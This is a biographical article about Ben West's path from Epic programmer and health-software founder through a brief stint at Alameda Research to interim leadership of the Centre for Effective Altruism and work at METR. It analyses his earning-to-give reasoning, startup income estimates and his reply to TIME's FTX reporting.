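# Ben West: from software entrepreneur to the Centre for Effective Altruism and METR

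## Who is Ben West, and why did a programmer choose to earn money for charity?

Ben West is an American software developer and company founder who pledged to give away most of his income, started a company in the hope of having millions to donate, and later moved from funding charities to working for them. From April 2023 he was interim managing director of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences, group support and an online forum for the effective altruism movement. He then worked at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks follow. The career in outline:

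- About 2006 to 2014: programmer, then manager, at the health software company Epic
- Mid-2014: founder of Concinnity, later Health eFilings, which the company Alpha II eventually bought
- Date not given: a couple of months at Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm
- From late 2018: charitable work, with a side company, Statistok, since sold
- April 2023 to 2024: interim managing director of CEA
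- 2025: METR, as co-leader of a study of how long a task AI systems can complete
- Present status: formerly at CEA and METR

Much of this comes from a short career summary West wrote to open a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum in November 2023. Other people confirm the later jobs. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (2023) is dated 4 April, and on 28 December West (2023) announced a successor, who would start in 2024, in *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*. David Rein, a METR colleague, names West and Thomas Kwa as the study's co-leaders in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR now lists West as former technical staff, and West's EA Forum profile also lists both jobs as past roles.

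The early dates are less certain. West's start date at Epic is inferred from eight years there and the July 2014 founding date in Gust's *Concinnity*, a profile on a website for startups seeking investors. Merkatoris's local news report from late 2014, *Concinnity developing healthcare software to unlock funds for physicians*, places the idea for the company "years later" than West's departure from Epic, which would make the Epic years earlier. Such a gap is inconsistent with West's other accounts, which describe a move from a steady job into a startup after some time off to study the field.

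### Effective altruism and earning to give

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In *Sam Harris and Will MacAskill podcast transcript 2020*, Harris says the philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord started it. The movement grew out of Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to charity.

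People who accept the movement's aim can pursue it through direct work or by earning to give. Direct work means working on a problem oneself, usually at a charity or research body. Earning to give means choosing a job for its income in order to donate a large part of it. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that grew out of the movement, helps people make this sort of choice through research, one-to-one advice and a job board, according to the website of Benjamin Todd, who ran it for its first ten years. Its name is an estimate of the hours in a working life. An episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast gives the calculation as 40 hours a week, 45 weeks a year, for roughly 45 years, which comes to 81,000.

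West was interested in giving before any of this. In a 2016 *Huffington Post* interview with Linch, a fellow member of the movement, West traced that interest to Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, which argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Founders Pledge, an organisation through which entrepreneurs commit part of their proceeds to charity, prints that principle at the top of West's profile. West was struck by how little it seemed to cost to do good. He told Linch that someone on the US minimum wage is richer than 90% of the world and would still be richer than 88% after giving away a tenth of their income, and that this tenth would pay for thousands of deworming treatments for children.

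West found the effective altruism movement through a link to 80,000 Hours on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Until then he had "vaguely thought" that donating a lot of money was a good idea but had no framework for it.

### Eight years at Epic

Epic, based near Madison, Wisconsin, makes software that hospitals and clinics use to keep patient records. *Judy Faulkner*, a Becker's Hospital Review article about the company's founder, gives its revenue as roughly $5.8 billion a year. West worked there for eight years. His best-known work was an analytics platform that lets health organisations produce reports and measurements from their records. West told Linch that he made it at 20 and that almost every major healthcare organisation in the country had come to use it.

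It is hard to say how far to believe this. The claim about the platform's reach recurs in nearly the same words on the pages of METR and Founders Pledge, and the 2014 profile on Gust also calls West the platform's architect, but the subject usually supplies biographical notes of this kind, so the repetition adds little corroboration. Epic's size does make a wide reach plausible. In its *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, the company reported that groups using its software handled nearly 400 million outpatient visits and 13 million hospital admissions in 2014. But the same testimony compares Epic with rival systems that other hospitals used, so "almost every major" organisation looks like a generous description unless the platform also spread well beyond Epic's own customers. "Architect", the word in the profiles, is also a more modest claim than "made", because an architect designs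 a system that a whole team may then build.

At some point West moved from writing code to managing programmers. He is a "team lead" in the profiles and a "software developer/middle manager" in his own summary, but nobody gives a date for the change. When he later compared a charity job with a business career, the skill he had to offer was engineering management. His years at Epic also gave him what careers advisers call career capital, meaning skills, contacts and reputation that widen a person's later options. In 80,000 Hours' *Podcast with Ben West, who expects to donate tens of millions* (2015), West doubted that the company could have succeeded without that experience of the health software industry.

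West began donating during this period, and around 2011 he was giving to New Harvest, which works on substitutes for meat. By the time he founded the company, his donations had passed $100,000, according to Linch, who gives no breakdown. Spread over all eight years at Epic, that would average $12,500 a year, or more if he started donating partway through.

When Linch asked what had made West decide to earn to give, West replied that "calling it a 'decision' gives me too much credit." He was already a well-paid programmer before he heard of effective altruism, his salary made large donations possible, and he had not compared careers thoroughly. 80,000 Hours gives a somewhat different account, in which West read the organisation's website and went into entrepreneurship in order to give. The two accounts can both be true, since they concern different choices. West was a programmer before he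 had reasons to donate from his salary, while his company, in 2014, was a deliberate attempt to earn more for charity. He credits 80,000 Hours with help on only the more recent decisions.

### The case of the epidemiologist

When asked why anyone would choose earning to give over direct work, West gave Linch an example. Suppose you want to prevent the spread of malaria but know nothing about epidemiology. Jane, one of the world's leading epidemiologists, shares your goal but spends much of her time teaching. You could go back to school and hope to become a great epidemiologist yourself, or you could take a high-paying job and pay for Jane to stop teaching and do research full time. Unless you are seriously overconfident, West said, paying for Jane is "almost always going to be the right solution".

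The argument rests on comparative advantage, an idea from the economics of trade. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* explains it with two people who grow apples and oranges. One may grow both fruits faster, which is absolute advantage, but the other may still give up less of one fruit to grow the other, so both can gain by specialising. In West's example, the programmer gives up a large salary for every year spent on mediocre epidemiology, while Jane gives up excellent epidemiology for every term spent in a lecture hall.

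A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on Jane being exceptional. Say a programmer can donate G dollars a year, and it costs c dollars to free one hour of Jane's time. The donation buys G/c hours of her research. If the programmer could instead do H hours of research a year, and one hour of Jane's is worth k of the programmer's, then paying Jane produces more research when k is greater than Hc/G. With invented figures of $30,000 donated, $100 to free an hour and 2,000 hours in a working year, the donation buys 300 hours and Jane has to be nearly seven times as productive. Years lost to retraining lower that threshold, and a smaller donation raises it. A factor of seven is easy to believe if Jane is a world leader and the programmer is a novice starting late. If the charity's vacancy were for a programmer, k would be close to one and the same calculation would favour taking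 the job.

Other conditions don't depend on Jane's talent. Her university has to be willing to sell her teaching hours, and no other funder can have been about to buy them. There also has to be someone like Jane to fund, since another donor adds little to a field that has money but no good people to spend it on.

West said earning to give may be a good idea for someone with a strong comparative advantage in earning money "versus the labor needs charities have", and he thought this condition held in 2014. There were several things he would have funded with more money, and few effective charities needed an engineering manager. He added that staying in the private sector suited some of his personal goals. The advice depends on what charities are short of at the time. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, an EA Forum post, illustrates this with two campaigners against factory farming.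 One has a biology degree and long experience as an activist, and the other has a history degree and only a little experience. Normally the biologist should research meat replacements and leave the activism to the historian, even though the biologist is the better activist. But if the world had plenty of researchers and too few activists, the biologist should go into activism too.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* adds that some kinds of work are worth little without each other. For example, people who put on events need people to advertise them. Donors and staff need each other in the same way, because a movement made up only of donors would have nobody to pay.

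By 2022 West was hiring for CEA and hearing the argument from applicants. West (2022), in *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, describes applicants who reasoned that they were the best in the world at tuning their employer's obscure database, that no EA organisation needed such a person, and that they should therefore stay where they were. West thought they were considering the supply of labour but forgetting the demand for it. The world sometimes needs a mediocre graphic designer at an EA organisation more than it needs an excellent database specialist somewhere else. Applicants seldom know who else is applying, so West advised them to apply and let the hiring manager compare. The post concludes that the idea of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. As a recruiter, West had an interest in attracting more candidates, but the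 reasoning is sound, and it considerably weakens the claim of "almost always".

The answer can also change within a year. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to EA causes, collapsed in November 2022. In the 2023 thread, a reader asked West how much more valuable earning to give had become since a post he wrote the summer before the collapse. West replied that "it really depends" and guessed, with low confidence, that it was two to five times as valuable for farmed animal welfare, two to ten times for building the EA movement, one and a half to three times for global health, and between half and twice as valuable for AI safety. He thought a lobbyist probably had less reason to earn to give than a year earlier, because opportunities for direct influence had grown more than funding had shrunk.

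### The minimum-wage pledge

West had promised to give away everything he earned above the minimum wage. At the federal rate of $7.25 an hour, a full-time worker earns $15,080 a year. Someone earning $100,000 before tax would therefore give almost $85,000 under West's pledge, compared with $10,000 under the Giving What We Can pledge.

By 2016 West thought little of the idea. "In all honesty," he told Linch, "I don't think it was very well thought out." Someone who makes $100 an hour and spends an hour cooking to avoid a $10 takeaway stays under a spending limit but may have less left for charity. A salaried employee can't always earn more by working another hour, so the loss is less direct than in this example, but the criticism holds because the pledge limited West's spending when its purpose was to increase his giving. He suggested applying the limit only to spending that doesn't affect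 one's ability to earn, though he conceded that this "doesn't quite roll off the tongue the same way."

He did not describe it as a hardship. It mostly meant going out less, and he had largely stopped thinking about it.

### Where West meant to give in 2016

New Harvest was an animal charity, but when Linch asked about future donations, West talked about artificial intelligence. He argued that whether chimpanzees go extinct depends on what humans do and hardly at all on what chimpanzees do. Unless something else wipes humanity out first, he said, people will almost certainly build AI systems that stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, and humanity will then no longer control whether it survives. Its survival would therefore depend on the first superhuman AI being safe, and "we may only get one shot at it."

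The comparison breaks down in an important way, because chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, whereas people will design these systems. That is the only reason a donation could help. The idea of a single "first" system and a single attempt also depends on one machine pulling decisively ahead. If many systems of similar ability arrive gradually, there may be time to notice and correct faults. West gave no argument on that point in the interview and referred readers to a popular blog for a better introduction.

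He also didn't name an organisation to fund, or say whether AI safety was short of money or short of researchers, which the epidemiologist example suggests is what a donor most needs to know. His own giving later went elsewhere. In the 2023 thread, West described a policy of donating where he disagreed with Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the movement. He said this came down to animals and "downside-focused" work, which tries to prevent the worst possible futures.

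Some of West's later comments on the EA Forum are also more guarded about the theory. He discusses the claim in early writing on AI risk that a system trained to maximise reward would end up seeking power whatever its goal. He notes that this is provable in certain settings, but thinks it is worth re-examining because much of modern machine learning does not reward a model for maximising one fixed objective. He expects to see more power-seeking if training comes to rely more on reward.

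## How did founding a company to fund charity turn out?

West had once put the company's chance of failure at 50% or more, but it lasted eight years and was sold. The sale gave West money to set aside for charity, but the amount is not public.

### What the company sold

The product responded to a change in how the US government pays doctors. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, rewarded medical practices for reporting data on the quality of their care. From 2016, practices that did not report would instead lose 2% of their Medicare income. Merkatoris reported West's estimate that practices were missing out on up to $4 billion. Smaller practices usually left the reporting to a member of staff, and the rules were complicated and kept changing. West hoped to sell to groups of 25 to 200 physicians.

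The software took data from whatever electronic records a practice already kept, put it into the required format and submitted it to Medicare. It combined duplicate entries from different records systems so that each patient had a single record. West told Linch that the software also helped doctors find patients who weren't getting appropriate care.

Customers paid an annual fee for each doctor or other provider. Gust's *Health eFilings*, a profile aimed at investors, puts the average customer's return at almost thirty times the fee, because of the penalties avoided. This is a sales claim, and it implies that the fee was small relative to the penalty. For a hypothetical penalty of $3,000, the fee would be about $100, and the company would need ten thousand doctors to bring in $1 million a year.

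### From a one-year trial to outside investors

West is risk-averse by nature, according to *Ben West*, an undated interview summary from 80,000 Hours. He didn't know which group of founders to compare himself with when predicting his income. He used his remaining holiday at Epic to research startups one day a week, then resigned and gave himself a year to see whether he could get any customers.

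In *What I learned quitting my job to found a tech startup*, West described the start as aimless. He had few ideas in the first month, and they turned out to be bad. To keep up "some illusion of progress" he wrote a small program that he considered trivial. Few other people knew that area of health software, so they did not find it trivial, and the program became the company's focus.

80,000 Hours says the company got its first customer within three months. This is hard to reconcile with Merkatoris's report, which describes the company as having no revenue and still looking for a pilot site after 13 November 2014, at least four months after its launch. Perhaps the customer had signed up without paying, or West was counting from a later date. Around fifty people from the effective altruism community offered to help with the first direct sales push.

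Y Combinator, a selective programme that funds and trains new companies, rejected West's application. Soon afterwards he teamed up with a serial entrepreneur, and they raised about $1 million of venture capital. A regulatory filing supports that figure. *Health care tech company raises funds*, from In Business Madison, reports that the filing showed $935,000 from ten investors, out of a planned $1.5 million.

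Biographies disagree about whether West was the founder or a cofounder. METR's *Ben West* calls him "founder/CTO" (chief technology officer), while Founders Pledge and Centre for Effective Altruism's *Ben West* call him "cofounder and CTO". They probably differ because West founded the original business, Concinnity, and then cofounded the company it became, Health eFilings. He launched Concinnity in mid-2014, and Merkatoris mentions no partner. Health eFilings, which took in the investors' money, dates from April 2015.

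None of these accounts names the serial entrepreneur. It may have been Robert Hopton, who was chief executive by February 2017, according to the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation's *Madison-based health care IT startup certified as Qualified New Business Venture* (2017). The state agency authorised up to $1.25 million in tax credits for the company's investors. At a credit rate of 25%, that would cover up to $5 million of investment, but the company may have raised much less.

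### The sale and the donations

Alpha II, a Florida company that sells medical billing software, bought Health eFilings in August 2022. By then West had been in charitable work for nearly four years. Becker's Hospital Review's *Revenue cycle company Alpha II acquires clinical data analytics company* dates the announcement to 18 August, and Corum Group's *Corum Client Health eFilings Acquired by Alpha II, backed by WestView Capital* (2022), a press release from the seller's adviser, confirms the year. Kennedy's *Health eFilings Acquired by Alpha II* reports that the companies released no financial terms, and West said in 2023 that he couldn't disclose the price.

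This makes it hard to check his forecast. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, West expected to donate $10–20 million, with at least a 50% chance that the company would fail and leave him nothing to give. The $10–20 million may have been the payoff from success, in which case the average over both outcomes was $5–10 million at most, or it may already have been an average, in which case success had to bring in at least $20–40 million. The second reading is possible because when he told Linch in 2016 that his expected income was about 20 times his old salary, he meant an average that allowed for failure. He also told Linch, six years before the company was sold, that starting it had been the right decision.

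The best public clue to the outcome is a comment West made in January 2023. While defending an estimate of what YC founders earn, he mentioned that YC had rejected him but that he "still had returns roughly similar to what's estimated here". The estimates ranged from $1.1 million to $9.9 million a year, and he didn't say which he meant or how many years he was counting. He would have made about $5 million before tax in four and a half years at the lowest figure, or about $30 million in eight years at $3.8 million, so the forecast could have been right or much too low.

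West put money for donations into a donor-advised fund straight after the sale, and gave tax as his reason for doing so quickly. A donor-advised fund is an account held by a charity, which makes grants on the donor's advice. The donor can't take the money back, but can claim the tax deduction at once and take years to choose the recipients. In November 2023, fifteen months after the sale, West thought he had distributed only about 20%. The rest had not yet paid for any charitable work, and he did not say why he was distributing it slowly.

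West put less into the fund because he gave partly by taking a lower salary from CEA. He worked out that this was more tax-efficient than donating to CEA and having the money come back as pay. In the US, an employee who donates part of a salary may still owe payroll tax on it, but nobody owes tax on salary that is never paid. The size of the fund therefore understates what he gave up, though he has published neither figure.

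During this period West also founded Statistok, a side project that sold analytics to people who post on TikTok. Product Hunt's *Statistok* includes the claim that paying users had increased their views by 190%, but gives no time period or comparison group. According to METR, a company called Rei Exitus bought Statistok. West said it sold for "way less money" than Health eFilings.

### Wealth, control and career capital

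West had a reason besides money for becoming a founder. In the essay on quitting his job, written four months into running the company, he said he had been torn between finance and a startup and had picked the startup because he thought it would build more career capital. By then he was less sure, writing that the idea "still doesn't seem completely idiotic" but didn't seem completely true either.

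His doubts drew on the work of the business scholar Noam Wasserman, who argues that founders often have to choose between getting rich ("Rich") and staying in charge ("King"). A valuable company needs excellent staff, and West thought excellent people would not agree to be a founder's lackeys. A founder who insists on control therefore ends up with weaker staff and a weaker company. Founders of successful companies also tend to lose the top job sooner, since running a large company takes abilities they may not have.

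West wanted control mostly so that he could learn. As a founder he dealt with law, accounting, customers and business partners as well as software, and found that he enjoyed some of it. He could have kept learning by hiring people who shared his existing skills and doing the unfamiliar work himself, but he chose to make money, which required hiring people who were good at what he was bad at. By 2017 Hopton was chief executive and West was CTO, which fits this choice, although West may have had other reasons for giving up the post. West also guessed that a startup's first or second employee might get most of the same experience, with more freedom than the founders.

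80,000 Hours was then recommending tech startups as one of the best options for career capital. West went through the reasons one at a time:

- **Entrepreneurial skills.** He felt that he was learning quickly, but thought the statistics did not show that founders in general do.
- **Technical skills.** Most of his technical work was drudgery that a big company would give to someone less skilled. A programmer would learn "way more" at the big company.
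- **Contacts.** He agreed entirely. He met more interesting and influential people in a week than he would have in a year at a large employer.
- **Prestige.** People seemed impressed, but founders who go back to ordinary jobs earn about the same as people who never left.

He concluded that founding a company built more career capital than a programming job, but that the difference was smaller than 80,000 Hours had implied. In the later interview he added that founders who fail once are no more likely to succeed the next time, and that the useful contacts mostly come after the business starts to do well. Founders whose companies fail therefore have fewer of these contacts, though they are the ones who most need a new job.

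The point about pay is weaker than it looks, because if former founders earn as much as people who stayed in employment, their time away did not damage their later salaries. That is reassuring for someone whose company has an even chance of failing. It is also weak evidence about charity jobs, where an employer may value a founder's range of experience more than a software company would. West sounded more positive in 2023, when he said that a failed founder who had reached $10 million a year in revenue with respected investors would still have an impressive CV. He admitted he was mostly speculating, because he knew few such people.

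### What a Y Combinator founder earns

Four months after the sale, West tried to work out what founders in general could expect to earn. In *Entrepreneurship ETG [earning to give] Might Be Better Than 80k Thought*, West (2022) repeated a calculation that Ryan Carey had made for 80,000 Hours. Carey had estimated that Y Combinator founders averaged $2.5 million a year, mostly in the value of their shares. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists Carey's article under May 2014, shortly before West launched Concinnity.

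West added up the latest valuations of YC's top companies and got $561.5 billion, or $142 million for each of the 3,951 companies that had gone through the programme. He assumed that the founding team owned 35%, or about $50 million, and that a team had 2.3 people, which leaves nearly $22 million per founder. The average company was 4.6 years old, so the average founder had made about $4.7 million a year. Carey had estimated $18 million per founder over seven years. The total per founder had risen by only about a fifth, and most of the increase in annual income came from dividing by fewer years. West wasn't sure whether companies were growing faster or whether this was a quirk of the data.

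More careful versions of the calculation, using each company's own age, gave $3.8–9.9 million a year. Because founders usually wait years for their money, West also discounted it. He valued N dollars received in Y years at N(1 − d)^Y, where d is the annual discount rate. Health eFilings took eight years to sell, and $1 million received after eight years is worth about $360,000 at a 12% discount rate and $168,000 at 20%. He took 12% from the average return on the US stock market and 20% from figures he had heard for the returns to building the effective altruism community.

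| Annual discount | Per company, all | Per company, excluding post-2019 | Per founder-year, all | Per founder-year, excluding post-2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.77m | $8.17m | $4.56m | $9.87m |
| 12% | $1.98m | $4.28m | $1.84m | $3.98m |
| 20% | $1.34m | $2.90m | $1.06m | $2.30m |

The "founder-year" columns give more weight to companies that have existed for longer. In some columns, West left out companies founded after 2019 because they had had little time to become valuable. The values in those columns are about 2.2 times those in the others at every discount rate, which suggests that he removed the young companies from the count he divided by but kept their value in the total. Any young company that was already worth a lot would then push the average up, so the top of his range is probably too high. His discount formula, however, makes the estimates too low. For an investment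 that grows by 12% a year, the usual method is to divide by 1.12 for each year, which makes the $1 million worth about $404,000.

West himself listed several limits. Many of the valuations were for companies that had not yet been sold or gone public, so the founders could not necessarily turn their shares into cash. He counted every company outside the top list as worth nothing, which he guessed lowered the total by about 5%. He also treated a founder's tenth million as just as useful as the first, which is more reasonable for someone donating the money than for someone spending it on themselves.

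Several commenters replied that 2014 to 2021 had been a bubble. West answered that Carey's figures focused on companies from 2005 to 2009, and that the two most valuable, Airbnb and Stripe, dated from 2008 and 2009. That is some evidence that a company can outlast a recession, but it doesn't address the concern that valuations were inflated, since West still valued both companies at 2022 market prices. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought startups were so risky that their payouts should be discounted by 40–50% a year, which would leave very little of the value of a payout eight years away. West doubted that returns on invested money were a good guide to returns on work.

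### An applicant's chances

The most damaging objection is that West's average covers only founders YC has accepted, and very few of them earn anything close to it. Tyler Maule pointed out in the comments that YC accepts about 2% of applicants, that roughly all of the value comes from the top 8% of its companies, and that the top five hold a quarter of it. West had noted in the post that his estimates didn't account for YC rejecting most applicants.

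An applicant's expected income is pA + (1 − p)R, where p is the chance of acceptance, A is the average income of accepted founders and R is the average income of rejected applicants. With p at 2% and A at $3.8 million, the first term is $76,000 a year. If rejected applicants earned nothing, the expected income would be that $76,000, one-fiftieth of the $3.8 million. If they all went back to jobs paying $150,000, it would be $223,000, of which $147,000 would come from those jobs.

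West replied that multiplying everything by the acceptance rate is wrong because rejected applicants' earnings are not zero, and offered his own company as an example. He is right about the arithmetic, and his case shows that a rejected founder can do well. But one success is almost no evidence about the average, and founders whose companies failed are less likely to write posts about founder income. Maule answered that he had never assumed rejected applicants earned nothing, only that they would do much worse on average.

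West thought it reasonable to spend six to twelve months building a company and close it if YC or another top incubator said no. Suppose this costs a programmer one year's salary of $150,000, and that a successful applicant then spends five years as a founder. At $3.8 million a year, a 2% chance of getting in is worth about $365,000 more than staying in the job, which is more than the attempt costs. At $1.3 million a year, close to West's lower discounted figures, it is worth about $115,000 more, which doesn't cover the cost. Both results assume that the programmer has average odds of acceptance and would then do as well as the average founder, but someone who only just gets in has less reason to expect a success like Stripe.

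West's conclusion was more cautious than his title, even for people who could get in. He thought the incomes were roughly similar to those in quantitative finance and, with the 20% discount, not far from the higher estimates he had heard for the value of direct work. He expected the most successful founders to be unusually good at direct work too, so he did not think the figures were a strong argument for choosing a startup over a charity job.

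## How did West come to lead the Centre for Effective Altruism, and what happened there?

West took over the Centre for Effective Altruism because its director resigned after the collapse of FTX, whose founder West had worked for five years earlier. He ran the organisation from February 2023 to February 2024, while it looked for a permanent director.

### Three months at Alameda Research

Sam Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in late 2017. Its early investors and its staff came from the effective altruism movement, and the plan was to donate the profits. West left Health eFilings to join in early 2018 and quit about three months later, when roughly half the staff walked out. His *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023) is the fullest account of his time there.

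West said the move was "very costly" for him but gave no figures. In 2024 he told a reader that staying at Health eFilings "would almost certainly have been more valuable".

West thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their one-to-one meetings and played video games instead of talking. He also recalled that Alameda made less money while he was there than it would have made by buying and holding bitcoin. Bitcoin lost about half its value in the first three months of 2018, so if those were West's three months, the firm did very badly. He considered Alameda a failure when he left and blamed Bankman-Fried for most of it.

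Later that year some of the remaining staff started the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. West therefore never saw the dealings between the two firms that led to criminal charges. When a reader asked in 2023 whether he had sensed something wrong at Alameda, West recalled "a huge range of dysfunctions, but not people endorsing theft."

### Joining CEA and stepping in

West dates his direct work from late 2018, which leaves some months after Alameda unexplained. It is also unclear when he joined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), whose announcement of his 2023 appointment gives neither a starting date nor his previous role. The best clue is a February 2023 comment in which West marvelled at "how different CEA is today from when I joined" and gave much of the credit to its director, Max Dalton. Dalton had been in charge for about four years, so West probably arrived early in that period or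 shortly before it. West wrote posts about recruitment and about why CEA's online team did not give more work to freelancers. These suggest that he worked on that team, which runs the EA Forum, but they don't establish his job title.

By 2022 FTX was worth billions. TIME magazine reported that its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months that year. The exchange collapsed in November 2022 after Alameda had used FTX customers' deposits, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. CEA was exposed partly because Bankman-Fried had sat on its board until 2019. It was also a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the US and the UK, rather than a separate legal body, and the UK regulator was investigating the British charity.

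Dalton resigned in February 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Max Dalton transitioning to an advisory role* (2023) quotes him explaining that since November the job had changed from building a team and a product to dealing with journalists, stakeholders and lawyers. He thought he was less good at the new work.

Dalton wanted to leave immediately, and the boards of Effective Ventures needed time to choose even a temporary replacement. In the meantime, West served as "transition coordinator". He described the role as doing the minimum needed to keep CEA running and begin the search for a director, and told readers that if all went well they "shouldn't even notice that I'm here."

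### The reply to TIME

In March 2023 TIME reported that several leaders of the movement had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried by 2019. According to its sources, at least three people had told Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and refused to adopt standard business practices. TIME also reported that Alameda's other managers had offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned, and that when he refused, they left in 2018 along with about half of the 30 employees.

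West replied later that month. He began by declaring as a conflict of interest that he had given up his own company to join Alameda, that the move had gone wrong within months, and that he blamed Bankman-Fried. This history would probably make him hostile to Bankman-Fried, so his more favourable memories carry some extra weight. But he did not mention another interest. He was CEA's transition coordinator at the time, and TIME had criticised the leaders of the movement CEA served. He did say that the views were his own and not his employer's.

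West agreed with TIME about the accounting. Naia Bouscal, a former colleague, had told the magazine that Alameda did not know how much money it had. West remembered the same problem and thought he could plausibly have predicted that a startup with bad books would still have them when it was large. He could not understand how bad they became. FTX had audited accounts and had passed checks by major investors, yet Bankman-Fried was circulating a balance sheet with an $8 billion entry for a "hidden poorly labeled account".

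He disagreed with TIME's sources about two aspects of Bankman-Fried's character:

- **Threats.** One person who had warned others told TIME that Bankman-Fried's attitude was "I could destroy you". West had advised people not to take jobs at Alameda, both while he worked there and afterwards, and knew of no retaliation. His severance agreement did not forbid him to criticise the firm.
- **Money owed to colleagues.** Early executives believed that Bankman-Fried had gone back on an agreement about who would own Alameda. West was at least 80% confident that the story was more complicated. He had left before anyone signed the paperwork for his own shares, and most startups would have given him nothing. Alameda paid him in cash for the amount they had informally agreed, at its latest valuation.

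Neither experience is strong evidence against the article. Discouraging a few job applicants threatened Bankman-Fried less than complaining to the movement's leaders and funders did, so he may have had less reason to threaten West. A commenter noted that a former head of FTX US had given an account similar to that of TIME's source. The former head said that after he made a formal complaint in April 2022, he was told Bankman-Fried would ruin his professional reputation and was given an apology to deliver. West conceded he could not be sure that Bankman-Fried had never tried to damage West's reputation. A fair payment for one departing employee's shares is also compatible with a broken agreement over control of the whole firm.

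Readers also disagreed about West's summary of the article. He took its main argument to be that early employees knew enough to predict something bad and told EA leaders, who were partly responsible for the collapse because they did too little. One reader thought TIME was instead arguing that the leaders should not have promoted Bankman-Fried as a model. None of the early employees in the article claimed to have foreseen fraud on that scale. The article also gave prominence to MacAskill's later support, including his reply of "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried. Another reader defended West's interpretation because the article seemed to hint that leaders had known or suspected more than they admitted.

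The first reader's version is harder to answer, because people can have doubts about vouching for a man whom several former colleagues call dishonest without predicting a fraud. West acknowledged other valid criticisms in a footnote, notably that FTX's leaders had been involved in the movement, but he kept to the narrower argument.

### Warning signs and routine checks

West's main proposal was to rely less on noticing warning signs. He thought they were unreliable protection if people had to argue over each one until they were nearly certain, and he preferred checks that happened by default.

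Some invented figures show why he might be right. Suppose 2% of very large donors are committing fraud, and that 80% of the fraudulent ones have disgruntled former colleagues and messy accounts, but so do 30% of the honest ones, because startups are often chaotic. Of 1,000 donors, 16 would be fraudsters with these warning signs and 294 would be honest people with the same signs. Someone who sees the signs should then put the chance of fraud at about 5%. That is too low to justify an accusation but high enough to justify an audit before taking $160 million, so the warnings were still useful and should have led to closer checks.

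FTX is an awkward example for West's proposal, because it had already passed an audit and investors' due diligence. One commenter had found that nobody asked the auditors to examine FTX's internal controls, and that the law did not require this of private companies. The commenter also quoted an argument that venture capitalists have little reason to look hard for fraud, since they expect most of their investments to fail and make their money on the few that succeed. A charity that relied on either check would have learned little about whether customers' money was safe. West called the information about the audit's scope helpful.

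Another commenter proposed a kind of insurance, in which other very rich donors would agree in advance to repay grants if the money turned out to come from fraud. This would not depend on anyone detecting the fraud, but donors would have to be willing to take on the risk.

West promised a later post with examples of default checks. His forum posts also include *Rates of Criminality Amongst Giving Pledge Signatories*, about billionaires who have promised to give away most of their wealth. A rate like that could replace the invented 2% above.

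Effective Ventures required its staff to get legal review before publishing anything about FTX. Under the later announcement of his successor, West appears to have commented that the process was "kind of annoying" but that he couldn't recall being prevented from saying something. Another staff member spent tens of hours on drafts and never published some of them. West's article was therefore one of the few inside accounts to appear that spring, and lawyers had a chance to object to it before it was published.

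### Interim managing director

CEA announced on 4 April 2023 that the boards had approved West as interim managing director. He said that CEA needed a director who could commit to at least four years, and that he did not feel able to do so. He gave no further reason. In an internal prediction market, CEA staff forecast that his term would last between six months and a year.

West announced his appointment on the forum with a series of jokes. He jokingly told the events team to hold its next San Francisco conference in the bay so that shrimp could attend, and told local groups to spend a third of their grants on castles, a reference to criticism of a manor house the movement had bought near Oxford. He also pretended to be baffled by the surge of interest in posts about the EA community the previous November.

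One commenter objected that the head of CEA should not be making "loads of gags and memes" during a fraud scandal and a regulator's inquiry. Others were relieved to see a leader in better spirits. West answered that the regulator would not care about memes on a small forum, and that people's habit of writing with PR in mind had made the movement's problems harder to solve. He also mentioned that he did not work for the British charity. This prompted a question about who held him accountable, since he was managing some of its staff, and he said he regretted bringing it up.

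The same post reported that connections made at CEA's events had roughly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and that engagement with forum posts on subjects other than the community itself had risen about fivefold in two years. West noted that the end of pandemic restrictions might have helped the events. All of this growth came before his appointment and is mostly to the credit of Dalton's tenure, though West was on the staff for at least part of that time.

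In July 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) posted a midyear update on its blog with a new public dashboard of results. On 20 November it appealed for money, expecting to be $3.6 million short in 2024. Eleven days earlier, West had estimated on the forum that donations to building the EA movement had become much more valuable. He had good reasons for thinking so, but CEA stood to benefit if people believed him.

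Dalton later called 2023 one of CEA's best years and credited West, the leadership team and the staff. He had worked closely with all of them and gave no figures, so his praise is good evidence that the handover went smoothly but weaker evidence about CEA's effect on the world.

### The Strategy Fortnight and the pause debate

West also used the forum to get people arguing about what the movement should do next. The EA Strategy Fortnight ran from 12 to 24 June 2023 and collected posts on the subject. A later debate series was about whether to push for a pause on AI development.

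West believes that people often fail to write about a subject because it never occurs to them, and that a deadline helps more than a cash prize. He first asked people to promise a reply, choosing those whose opinions authors would value. He then told prospective authors who would be reading, announced the event once five to ten had agreed, and sent reminders. He said this was "basically all I did for the AI Pause Debate", which he thought had gone fairly well. His aim was the modest one of getting people to write, and he offered no evidence that the debate had changed anybody's mind or any policy.

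### "Third Wave Effective Altruism"

West himself contributed an essay called "Third Wave Effective Altruism" to the fortnight. He took the term "waves" from feminism and the idea of a third wave from MacAskill.

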